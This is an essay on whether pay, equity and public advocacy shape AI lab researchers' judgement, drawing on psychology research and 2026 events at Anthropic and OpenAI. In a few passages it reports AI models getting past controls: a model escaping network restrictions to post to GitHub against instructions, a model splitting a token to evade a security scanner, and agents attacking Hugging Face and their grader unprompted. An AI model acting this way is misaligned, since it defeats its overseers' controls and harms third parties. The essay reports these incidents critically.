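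Hanna's salary is a good explanation of why she works at the lab, but a poor one of why she spent an hour defending the release on a podcast. Festinger and Carlsmith's students were paid for making one statement, whereas Hanna gets her salary every month whether or not she goes on podcasts, and colleagues who earn as much as she does turn interviews down. Her salary would explain the podcast better if interviews were part of her job. A colleague who defends the lab in an online argument that nobody asked him to join can hardly attribute that to his salary.

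She also chose her employer, perhaps over others that would have paid her well. Fore (2026) writes in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million* that Anthropic has increasingly tried to hire people motivated by the work rather than the money. Someone who thinks of herself that way would be uncomfortable concluding that she had said something for the money, however much she earns. So even if dissonance theory is right, high pay protects the judgement only of people who are willing to admit to themselves that they spoke for the money.

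The other premise, that having an excuse for writing an essay keeps the writer's attitude from shifting, also seems weak. The students in that experiment who were simply told to write had a good explanation for their essays, yet their attitudes still shifted.

Some evidence, though, suggests that pay can protect judgement. When Echterhoff and colleagues paid people to adapt a description to a listener, the descriptions became more slanted but the speakers' memories didn't. In *A Test of a Model for Commitment* (1966), Kiesler and Sakumura paid people different amounts to act consistently with a belief they already held, then gave them a strong message against it. Those paid more resisted the message less. Mara agreed with the release from the start, so being paid well to defend it might leave her more open to a critic than defending it for nothing would.

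But in both experiments people received money for a particular task, so the results fit Hanna and Mara less well than they fit a consultant who charges $5,000 per interview and privately disagrees with her client.

### What staff stood to gain in 2026

Festinger and Carlsmith's students also had no financial interest in whether the tasks were enjoyable. Lab employees who own shares in their company benefit financially when it does well, and those shares can be worth much more than their salaries.

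NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* (2026) explains the average of about $44 million per Anthropic employee, which is based partly on figures the company disclosed when it listed its shares in November 2026. On 30 September, staff held options to buy 1.77 billion shares and awards of another 1.03 billion that they would receive on meeting certain conditions. At the offer price of $83, these shares were worth about $232.5 billion, or $43.9 million for each of 5,300 employees. Subtracting the average of $2.91 per share that staff would have to pay to use their options lowers this to about $43 million.

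Most employees probably have much less. Anthropic had only about 940 employees at the end of 2024, and those who joined early generally got more shares and paid less for them. The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*, a Reuters report, cites an outside estimate that 598 employees other than the founders would hold at least $100 million each, and another estimate that about 2,800 current and former employees would have at least $1 million in shares they had already earned. The filing doesn't show who holds what, and Reuters couldn't verify either figure.

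Salaries are small by comparison. In 2024, Anthropic advertised an administrative job at $140,000 to $190,000 a year and described equity as a major component of total pay. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026), the chief executive's salary in 2025 was $654,167, out of a package of $17.96 million, mostly in shares and options.

Employees have to stay at the company to receive much of this wealth. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* (2026) reports that they earn most of their share awards over four years. Staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading and another 35% after the company's 2026 results.

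These figures come from one company at an extraordinary moment and aren't necessarily typical of AI labs. If a Google DeepMind researcher holds shares in its parent company, Alphabet, their value also depends on search and advertising, so any one model release should matter less to her.

### A stake in being right, or in feeling right?

Owning shares could make people more careful. If a reckless release would ruin the company, a researcher with $10 million in shares has a strong reason to want the release decision to be correct.

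But a researcher who wants the company to decide correctly may still have little reason to judge it correctly herself. Suppose that Hanna has $10 million in shares and would lose $4 million of it by resigning. If she looks hard at the safety tests and objects, there is perhaps one chance in a thousand that she prevents a mistake that would halve the share price, so doing this is worth about $5,000 to her on average. If looking hard convinces her that she can't go on working there, she loses $4 million. These numbers are invented, but with almost any realistic ones she would have a much stronger financial reason to think well of her lab than to find out whether that opinion is right.

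A researcher who intends to give the money away still has a stake. According to Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* (2026), employees who joined before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares to charity, and the company will add three for each one they pledge. If Mara pledges 10,000 shares on those terms, her chosen charities get 40,000, and a 10% fall from $83 a share costs them about $332,000. She may let that loss affect her judgement more readily than a loss of her own, because protecting the charities' money doesn't feel like greed.

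A researcher who has already sold her shares and has several million dollars in the bank can resign or criticise her employer without worrying about rent. So very high pay could eventually make her more independent, provided that she no longer has much to lose by speaking or leaving.

### Do people believe what pays them?

Economists have studied whether pay bends judgement in financial advice, where they can compare what people recommend with what they choose for themselves. Chen and Gesche (2017), in *Persistent Bias in Advice-Giving*, asked advisers to recommend one of three investments to less informed clients. They designed the riskiest one so that only people who enjoy risk would want it. About half of the advisers who were offered a bonus for recommending it did so, compared with 4% of those who weren't. All the advisers then gave advice again, this time without a bonus. Those who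 had been offered one the first time were still nearly six times as likely as the other advisers to recommend the riskiest investment, and they also chose it more often for themselves.

The bonus gave the advisers an obvious excuse for their first recommendation, but the excuse wasn't enough to protect their judgement, because they kept recommending the risky investment when nobody was paying them to. Chen and Gesche suggest that the advisers couldn't use the excuse because they wanted to keep thinking of themselves as incorruptible. Hanna would be in the same position if she prides herself on not working for the money. However, the experiment compared a bonus with no bonus, so it doesn't show that a larger bonus would have biased the advisers more. They might have found it easier to admit being swayed by a very large one.

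In *Bribing the Self*, Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues (2020) varied when advisers learned which product would earn them a commission. Those who knew before they assessed the products gave more biased advice than those who found out afterwards. Advisers who only cared about the money could have recommended the profitable product either way. The difference suggests that some needed to convince themselves it was the better one, which was harder once they had formed an opinion. Lab staff are like the first group in that they know about their shares before they read any test results.

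Professionals may also follow their own bad advice. *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) found that Canadian advisers typically invested their own money much as they told their clients to. They traded often, chased recent returns and bought expensive funds, even after leaving the industry. So most of them probably believed their advice. But their pay may not have caused their beliefs, since people who already believe in picking funds are more likely to become advisers.

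Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, studied the homes that managers in mortgage securitisation bought and sold for themselves. These managers packaged home loans into investments, so they were well placed to notice trouble in the housing market. If they had privately expected a crash, they should have sold their houses in 2004–2006, or at least put off buying bigger ones. On average they did neither, and some groups bought especially aggressively. Good pay evidently didn't keep these managers' judgement independent of their business. But it may not have made their judgement worse either, since many people with no connection to mortgages also failed to see the crash coming.

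A similar test wouldn't work well for AI researchers, because whether they sell their shares is some evidence of how they view the company's profits but little evidence of how they view its safety tests. Mara might sell her Anthropic shares just to buy a house, or keep them because she expects the company to make money from a release that she considers dangerous.

The best evidence that ownership itself changes beliefs comes from a 2007 study of squatters by Di Tella and others, which Schwardmann and colleagues cite. Some of the squatters received legal rights to their land more or less by chance, and they became more favourable to free markets than those who didn't. Because the rights were given out largely by chance, the squatters' earlier opinions can't easily explain the difference. But the new owners may have had good reasons to change their minds, if owning land taught them something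 about markets that the others hadn't seen. A researcher whose shares rise a hundredfold learns nothing comparable about whether three weeks of safety testing was enough.

The evidence moderately favours the view that the kind of pay AI labs offer bends judgement. The argument that high pay protects judgement applies to one-off fees for saying things people disbelieve, and lab staff are mostly not paid that way. The evidence for bias involves financial stakes more like theirs, but none of it comes from AI labs, and nobody has shown that a $40 million stake distorts judgement more than a $400,000 one. Extra money may make little difference once a person has plenty of reasons to think well of her employer.

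Anthropic's rapid growth might make it possible to test whether high pay protects or bends judgement. Two researchers hired a few weeks apart, on either side of a jump in the company's valuation, could have very different amounts at stake while doing the same job. An outside organisation could survey such pairs anonymously about how likely a given release is to cause serious harm. If those with more to lose consistently gave lower estimates, despite having similar access to the evidence, their larger stake would be a likely reason. Any one company may have too few such hires for the survey to detect a modest difference, so it would probably have to include several labs.

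## What do AI lab researchers defend in public, and has defending it changed their minds?

Hanna and Mara are invented, but staff at real labs have spent years defending similar decisions. They often appeal to a doctrine, a general account of why their lab's way of building or releasing models is good for safety. OpenAI has relied mainly on staged release and iterative deployment, and Anthropic on the race to the top.

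### Staged release

Staged release means making a model available in steps, to more people or in larger versions each time, while watching for harm. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that writes text. That February, *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced that OpenAI wouldn't release the trained model because of concerns about malicious uses. OpenAI released a much smaller version instead, as "an experiment in responsible disclosure".

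OpenAI seems to have adopted the doctrine of "staged release" after it had already decided to withhold the full GPT-2 model. MIT Technology Review reports that the company revised its stance in May and began to describe a staged release of successively larger versions. The version released in February was 8% of the full size, and OpenAI released four sizes over nine months.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), an academic report, describes the aim as allowing time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. It also warns that outside testers may fear losing their early access if they publish unflattering results, so a neutral board might be better placed to choose them.

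A more basic objection is that holding back a model gains little time if other people release something similar. By the time OpenAI published the largest GPT-2, other developers had already released larger models. In its *GPT-2 1.5B release*, OpenAI said it had kept to its plan anyway to give other developers a test case of the whole process. Leaks can also shorten the delay. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked after 12 days.

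OpenAI's main reason for caution had shifted from the danger of GPT-2 to the value of finishing its test of a release process. People who have publicly committed to a plan might well look for a new reason to continue it. But the new reason was also decent, since other developers learn less from a half-finished test.

### Iterative deployment

Iterative deployment is the doctrine that releasing successive models lets society and developers learn and adapt. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* quotes OpenAI as saying that steady improvement allows the world "to engage with the technology as it evolves". The company also learns from real use what can go wrong, and can design the next safeguards accordingly.

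In July 2026, OpenAI applied the doctrine to its own failures. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, built to work alone for very long periods, that OpenAI staff had been using internally under monitoring. In one test, they told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the test's own instructions said to post them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a hole in the restrictions meant to keep it offline, then posted to GitHub. In another case, it split a password-like token into two pieces so that a security scanner wouldn't recognise it.

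OpenAI paused internal access, built new tests from these incidents, and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions instead of judging each one separately. It then restored limited access. It concluded that the experience had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment", because no fixed set of tests could have anticipated everything.

How much this success should have reinforced the doctrine depends on how much more likely it was if the doctrine is right. Suppose Mara puts the chance that iterative deployment is a safe way to develop models at 50%. She expects almost any new model to fail in unforeseen ways once people use it, whether or not the doctrine is right, so the failures alone shouldn't change her mind. If she thinks the company would catch a failure before it did damage 90% of the time if the doctrine is right and 60% of the time if it's wrong, this success should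 raise her estimate to 60%. If the next failure damages somebody else's systems first, her estimate should fall to 27%, whereas someone who would count both outcomes as support for the doctrine learns nothing from either.

The July incidents also support a narrower claim than the doctrine. They are evidence for limited, monitored use inside a company, which OpenAI also calls deployment, but they don't show that releasing a model to millions of people is a good way to find its faults. Even the internal use had effects that OpenAI couldn't undo. The model's GitHub post described a faster way to train a small language model, and although staff quickly closed it, competitors in a public contest had already seen the method. Six later record-setting entries cite the post. This failure was harmless, but the strongest objection to iterative deployment is that some won't be harmless, and developers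 can learn from a failure only if they can recover from it.

### The race to the top

The race to the top is the doctrine that a safety-minded lab at the frontier can lead competitors to raise their standards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gives an example in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice once a few people have done this. He denies that the doctrine means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

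There is some evidence that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy influenced other labs. Anthropic published the policy, which ties safeguards to how capable its models are, in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months, which Anthropic (2026) counts as a success. But governments also took a sudden interest in AI risk that autumn, so the other labs might have adopted similar policies anyway.

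Amodei acknowledges the main objection, which is that the race to the top works better if Anthropic is ahead, but being ahead also speeds up the field. He thinks the company's record vindicates the strategy overall, despite many mistakes. That is hard to check, because nobody can observe how fast or how carefully the other labs would have moved without Anthropic.

The doctrine that a lab's commercial success makes the whole industry safer could make self-persuasion more likely, though nobody has tested this. Under that doctrine, an argument for a profitable release is also an argument for safety, so a researcher like Mara can defend the release without feeling that she is speaking for the company's finances.

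### Staff who make the case

People other than executives also defend these doctrines. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* records that the company testified in Congress about synthetic media, including machine-written text, in mid-2019, during the staged release. Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on its scaling policy, has defended his approach on the 80,000 Hours podcast and in a long essay, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026).

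Much of the argument happens less formally. In the discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalls more than a dozen times when Anthropic employees described the policy as binding, and points to an online exchange with Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company. Someone who appears to be Hubinger disputes this in a reply, saying he was explaining when the text required a pause, not promising that the text would stay the same.

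These examples show which positions people took, but not what they believed. Unsigned statements are even less informative, because there is no individual whose earlier views can be compared with them. OpenAI's July post, for example, names only the company as its author. And staff who doubt their employer's position may say nothing in public.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

The best-documented change of position is Anthropic's. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as the research organisation GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced this commitment with a much weaker pledge.

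Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company will still delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors have contained the risk, it will wait until it can match them. The pledge therefore doesn't cover a close race against a careless competitor, which is the situation in which a pause would cost the company most. (Anthropic had issued four further versions by July.)

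The company's main argument is that pausing while others continue could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace of development. It also found its tests harder to interpret than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue convincingly that the risk is low, but the results don't show that the risk is high either. Governments had also done less than it hoped, and one company might be unable to meet the strictest security requirements on its own.

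Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME, more bluntly, that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Critics in the discussion called this a broken promise, and one said people had made career decisions because of that promise. Karnofsky wishes the original policy hadn't given such a strong impression of being a unilateral commitment to pause, which he thinks was never a good idea.

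### Four explanations for the same change

Anthropic dropped a pledge that its staff had been defending for more than two years, which is puzzling if arguing for something makes people believe it. The staff may have been defending the company as well as the pledge. If so, self-persuasion should have made them readier to accept whatever the company decided next, even as it made them reluctant to give up the pledge. This fits the Connecticut experiment, which suggested that loyalty to a group can change separately from views on the issues.

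The other explanations make different predictions.

| Explanation | What one would expect | What the public record contains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-persuasion | Staff who spoke for the pledge become attached to it, and staff who spoke for the company become readier to accept its decisions | No measurements of what staff privately thought before and after speaking |
| New evidence | Views shift when relevant facts arrive, including among people with no stake in the company | Anthropic cites ambiguous tests and slow regulation, but at least one outsider says the problem was obvious earlier |
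| Strategy | The pledge goes when it is about to become expensive | Leaders thought their models might well reach the next thresholds within two years |
| Staff turnover | Newcomers drop what their predecessors promised | The person who led the revision arrived after the original pledge |

Turnover can't be the whole explanation. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical essay, points out that Karnofsky wasn't at Anthropic when it made the commitments. But in 2023 he worked on the idea of such policies with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Amodei was already running Anthropic then and still is.

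Strategy almost certainly played a part, because the people involved say so. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to meet the next security requirements in time without a pause, or something with a similar effect, which could have lasted years. He didn't think such a pause would be good for Anthropic or reduce risk. The change could still be sincere, since a person can honestly conclude that a promise was a mistake when it becomes hard to keep, although that is also when the conclusion is most convenient.

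New evidence and self-persuasion are much harder to separate. Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025, a year before it happened, and he describes the lack of regulation as nothing new, so no single discovery seems to have prompted the revision. But he and his colleagues spent that year trying to apply the policy, and they may have learned things about its flaws that outsiders couldn't see.

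The security requirements show how hard it is to identify the cause. The critical commenter had warned Anthropic staff that they could never protect their models from state-backed hackers. By the commenter's account, nearly all of them dismissed this, and many said to trust a more experienced security specialist at the company. If that is accurate, they were probably overconfident. They might have talked themselves into that confidence, but those who trusted the specialist were persuaded by a colleague in the ordinary way. Karnofsky says he had already doubted that such protection was achievable if powerful AI arrived very soon.

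Old documents can help only with checking memory. A person who defends the new policy might come to remember the old one as looser than it was, and a critic might remember it as stricter. The original text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work fell behind. But METR's 2023 introduction to such policies had suggested an exception when other developers were racing ahead. *We're Not Ready*, an essay Karnofsky wrote before he joined Anthropic, also expressed uncertainty about which policies to advocate. He hoped these policies would build agreement on pausing under certain conditions, and he now says he expected this to work through regulation.

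These documents make his account of his own views fairly credible. They don't show what his colleagues told people at parties and conferences. Testing for self-persuasion among them would require something like private, dated forecasts from staff of how likely Anthropic was to pause if it crossed a threshold without adequate safeguards. If those who often defended the policy gave higher odds than equally informed colleagues who didn't, self-persuasion would be one possible reason, though people who already believed in the policy may also have been more willing to defend it.

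### Amodei asks for a slower pace

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published seven months after the revision, Anthropic's chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down (Amodei, 2026). He did so partly because he thought AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, as AI systems increasingly helped to build their successors. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to hack the system that was grading them. Nobody had asked the agents to attack those targets.

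His plan had three steps: outside evaluators embedded in each lab, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and eventually an international agreement. He said explicitly that pacing didn't mean halting training.

Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed and promised to adopt the evaluators too. Altman said his company had been discussing the pace of development a lot in recent weeks.

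Turnover can't explain a change in one person's position. Self-persuasion doesn't look like a good explanation for this one either, since a man who had spent years defending careful scaling should, if anything, have become more resistant to slowing down. Altman took a similar position at the same time, though he had been defending a different company and a different doctrine. Events that affected both companies are therefore a likelier cause than self-persuasion.

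Those events may not have been purely about safety. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted the awkward timing, as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto described interpretations ranging from a marketing ploy to a proposal that didn't go nearly far enough, and chose to take Amodei at his word. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would let the leading developers do safety work without giving up their commercial advantage, so either sincere belief or commercial strategy could explain the essay.

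Amodei's position also changed less than the headlines suggested. He still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could have learned little about the dangers of later models from the weak ones they had then. In November, he repeated that stopping or pausing AI development was infeasible and undesirable, while proposing laws that would include speed limits on AI systems improving themselves. Someone can consistently think that slowing down was wrong in 2023 and is right today. But someone protecting an old position would also say that the world had changed, so we can't tell from this explanation whether he is responding to new circumstances or defending his earlier view.

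### What staff say it did to their judgement

Two passages in Karnofsky's essay come close to being first-hand accounts of how speaking for a lab affects a person's thinking, but they suggest opposite conclusions.

He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked dangerous capabilities, or that safeguards were on track. Under the old policy, the opposite conclusion could have forced Anthropic to slow down or stop unilaterally. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls. Still, this suggests that a public commitment meant to make a lab careful can give its staff a reason to see less danger. But the pressure came from the consequences of the conclusion, and would have existed even if nobody had defended the company's position in public.

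He also worked on a 2025 report explaining to Anthropic's board and the public why the company believed its safeguards met its own standard. Writing it meant gathering information from across Anthropic, and he felt this left staff much better able to see their biggest weaknesses. Later, when people considered loosening a safeguard, they would point out that they'd have to explain the change in the next update.

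So having to defend a decision might sometimes improve a lab's judgement, though it probably matters what the defence has to include. A report on safeguards has to cover how they might fail, which resembles the exercise where student negotiators became less biased after writing down the weaknesses in their own case. But Hanna can talk on a podcast for an hour without mentioning the worst test result.

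People who argued for these policies can also change their minds in public. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant told a critic, whose view of such policies had differed, that it had "aged better than mine" and promised to write about why. The participant may not have worked at a lab.

These accounts are also retrospective, and people are bad at noticing when they have persuaded themselves. Karnofsky could feel the pressure on his risk assessments because he knew which answer would hurt the company. A researcher who has slowly talked herself into a doctrine might have nothing to report, because it would feel like having understood the issue better. The experiments on debaters, negotiators and law students avoided this problem by measuring beliefs directly, but none measured lab employees before and after they spoke for their employer.

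## What may AI lab staff say, and does it match what they think?

Researchers' public statements about their lab show what they believe only if they could have said something else. Contracts, company policies and reviewers limit what they can say, and some of those limits have changed considerably since 2024.

### Promises never to criticise

A nondisparagement agreement forbids a current or former employee from criticising the company. According to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, OpenAI had asked departing staff since at least 2017 to sign one that bound them for life. If they refused, the company threatened to take back shares they had already earned, often worth millions of dollars, or to make them impossible to sell. The journalist Kelsey Piper exposed the terms in Vox in May 2024. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes her as saying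 that merely acknowledging the agreement's existence violated it.

Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares. He said the provision should never have been in any document, and that he hadn't known about it. Piper then published leaked papers that cast doubt on that last claim, including incorporation documents for the company that handles OpenAI's equity. Business Insider notes that Altman had signed these in April 2023, though he may not have read every passage. In a statement reported in Windows Central's *ChatGPT4o may have 5 new voices*, OpenAI promised to drop the clause from its standard departure papers and to release former employees from it, except where both sides had promised not to criticise each other.

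Anthropic had also used such terms, though less harshly. Its cofounder Sam McCandlish wrote in 2024 that the company had never tied them to shares, but had included them by default in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. It began removing them that June. McCandlish later added that anyone who had signed such terms was now free to say so, even if the agreement had originally been secret, but that Anthropic would still honour existing obligations, such as those in mutual agreements.

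An agreement not to criticise a company doesn't require anyone to argue for it, so it gives people few arguments to persuade themselves with. But it makes their silence hard to interpret. Before May 2024, a former OpenAI employee who said nothing about a release might have approved of it, or might have kept quiet to avoid losing several million dollars.

### Whom can staff warn?

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws gave them little protection, because those laws deal with illegal conduct and many AI risks weren't yet regulated. They asked companies to stop using nondisparagement agreements to prevent criticism about risk, to let staff criticise them openly as long as trade secrets were protected, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously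 with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also asked companies not to punish people who made confidential information about risks public after the other channels had failed.

Only one of the five signatories who worked at a lab at the time gave their name, compared with six of the eight who had left. The numbers are tiny, but they suggest that working at a lab made people more cautious.

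OpenAI now has a formal policy that meets some of these requests. The current version of its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), published in January, covers the safety and social effects of OpenAI's technology as well as misconduct at work. OpenAI promises not to retaliate against people who raise concerns in good faith, and it offers ways to do so anonymously. AIWI, a group that works on whistleblowing in AI, had criticised the previous version but welcomed the new one's separate category for AI safety concerns. It also welcomed a bigger role for the compliance team, which partly addressed its worry that the legal team had conflicting interests.

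Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has also barred developers of frontier models from punishing certain employees who report a danger, and from using contracts to silence them. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The danger doesn't have to involve a crime, which partly addresses the letter's complaint about older laws. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report problems internally.

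But the act's special protection covers only staff whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. They can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to act. The act doesn't give them a similar right to disclose their concerns in a podcast interview.

Hanna's doubts about the release might not qualify, because thinking that the testing was too short is very different from having evidence of a specific catastrophic danger. She could raise her doubts internally, but to express them in public, she mostly has to rely on her employer's tolerance.

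### Who approves the paper?

AI labs also decide which of their researchers' papers are published. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing research. The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) identifies the newspaper's sources as seven current and former DeepMind scientists. According to an extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), the company delayed "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing.

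Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that researchers also said DeepMind had held back work in which Google's models did worse. They said it had held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models too, so the reviewers weren't simply trying to make Google look good. DeepMind told the Financial Times that its new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish.

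The economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI in September 2025. In a farewell message, he described a tension between doing rigorous research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to sources cited in eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded in a memo to staff that the company had to act as a responsible leader. Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's policy research, gave publishing constraints as a reason for leaving in 2024. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI in a Bad Light* quotes his explanation that OpenAI was now so high-profile that people reviewed its work from many angles.

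Selective publication can mislead a lab's own staff as well as the public. If a lab's researchers finish five studies that make a model look safe and five that make it look dangerous, reviewers might hold back three of the unfavorable ones. Mara works on another team and reads only the published studies. If she starts at 50% and each study multiplies or divides the odds by 1.2, she ends up 63% confident that the model is safe, although all ten studies would have left her at 50%. When she tells an interviewer that most of the research is reassuring, she will be sincere, but her belief will come from the selection of studies she read and not from self-persuasion.

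### Ten people with the same doubts

Even without a contract or a reviewer, people may keep quiet because nobody else is speaking. The economist Timur Kuran, who introduced the term preference falsification, explains this by giving each person a threshold, the number of others who have to speak before she will say what she really thinks.

Suppose ten people on Hanna's team privately think the release was a mistake. The first will say so whatever the others do. The second will speak once one person has, the third once two have, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for nine. Once the first speaks, the second does too, and eventually all ten have spoken.

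Now suppose the second person has just taken out a mortgage and waits for two people rather than one. The first speaks, and then nothing happens, because each of the others is waiting for at least two. A journalist would find a unanimous revolt in the first case and a lone malcontent in the second, although all ten have exactly the same opinion of the release in both. If it were the fifth person who had become slightly more cautious, four would speak. (Kuran used this kind of reasoning to explain why hardly anyone foresaw the revolutions of 1989.)

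A contract that raised everyone's threshold by one would silence the whole team, because nobody would be willing to speak first. An agreement not to criticise the employer after leaving could have much the same effect. If the person with a threshold of zero resigns and says nothing, the other nine stay quiet. They would all speak up if she explained as she left that the release was a mistake, provided they counted that as one person speaking.

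Some lab employees seem to see their situation this way. Hundreds of staff at Google and OpenAI signed a letter asking for limits on military AI and accusing the American government of trying to divide the companies. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, they wrote that trying to divide them "only works if none of us know where the others stand".

In the model, everyone has already made up her mind. In practice, nine colleagues who speak first may convince the tenth, so she may not have been hiding anything. If nine experts think the release was a mistake, that is decent evidence that it was.

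### Is there a gap between public and private views?

Someone who falsifies her preferences says one thing while continuing to think another. In self-persuasion, a person's views move towards what she says.

Hanna privately thought there was a 40% chance that the release was right, but in public she says 65%. If she still privately thinks 40%, she hasn't persuaded herself. If she now thinks 55%, arguing for the release may have moved her by up to 15 points, though her private estimate is still below her public one. If she now thinks 65%, the two estimates match, but that doesn't show whether she talked herself into it or learned something.

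If a lab's staff were clearly more critical in private than in public, that would be evidence that self-persuasion was incomplete, though it could still have changed their views a lot. An average gap could also hide big differences between people, with some completely convinced and others not at all. The tuition experiment gives some reason to expect a gap, because students who wrote in favour of higher fees still strongly disliked them afterwards.

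The gap is hard to measure because employees may not believe that a survey is anonymous. Researchers who study sensitive opinions sometimes get round this with a list experiment. They could randomly split 400 employees into two groups, then show one group three harmless statements, such as "I cycle to work", and the other group the same three plus "Our last release was a mistake". Everyone reports only how many statements they agree with. If the averages are 1.4 and 1.8, then about 40% agree that the release was a mistake, and nobody has had to admit it. If only 25% say so in a survey with their names on it, roughly 15% of employees are probably hiding their view. But with 200 people in each group, the margin of error would be something like 18 points either way, so even a gap of this size could be chance.

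Without such a survey, outsiders have to rely on people who talk to journalists anonymously. Seven did so about DeepMind's publication rules, and four spoke to WIRED about OpenAI's economic research, as beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* notes. Fortune (2024) also cites unnamed sources who said that OpenAI gave staff just nine days to test GPT-4o for safety before its launch. These accounts are good evidence that some employees had complaints they wouldn't make under their own names, but very little evidence of how many did, because journalists look for people with complaints and contented employees have less reason to call them.

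### What resignations can tell us

Resigning is a bigger sacrifice than talking to a journalist, so it is stronger evidence that someone objects, provided that is why they left. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on the safety of very advanced AI remained at the company by that August. He thought people were "sort of individually giving up". Jan Leike, who had led one of the teams, said publicly when he left that safety had taken a back seat to products.

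This suggests that working at OpenAI, and in some cases speaking for it, hadn't convinced these people that it was handling safety well. But the figures are one former employee's estimate, and people also leave because of better offers, exhaustion or a boss they dislike. Those who left may also have been the ones least prone to self-persuasion. We can't infer much from their departure about the 16 who stayed. They may have been more satisfied all along, or just as worried but hopeful of changing things from inside.

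Sometimes outsiders can't establish why a person left. KFGO, an American radio station, lists three cases at OpenAI from a single week in February 2026, and only the first is clearly someone leaving over a company decision. A researcher resigned over plans for advertising in ChatGPT, and said so in a newspaper essay. An engineer posted about the threat they felt AI posed, but KFGO's item doesn't mention a resignation. The third case was a safety executive who had opposed a plan to allow erotica. OpenAI said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false".

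Departing employees may also misremember when their doubts began. An email they sent to a colleague two years earlier would be better evidence that their public and private views differed at the time than what they say as they leave.

### A letter that the companies endorsed

On 28 July 2026, employees of several leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". In it, they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately control the pace of AI development, particularly as AI systems begin to automate AI research. Akrolsmir's copy of the list, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), shows 1,134 signatories on the first day, and the total soon passed 1,200.

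It would be a mistake to treat the statement as a revolt, even though it looks like a mass admission of private doubt. It doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet, and a policy specialist who had talked to many of the signatories said they didn't want a pause (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist signed it, and both companies endorsed it. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the statement's wording. Anthropic had itself called for a coordinated way to pause the month before.

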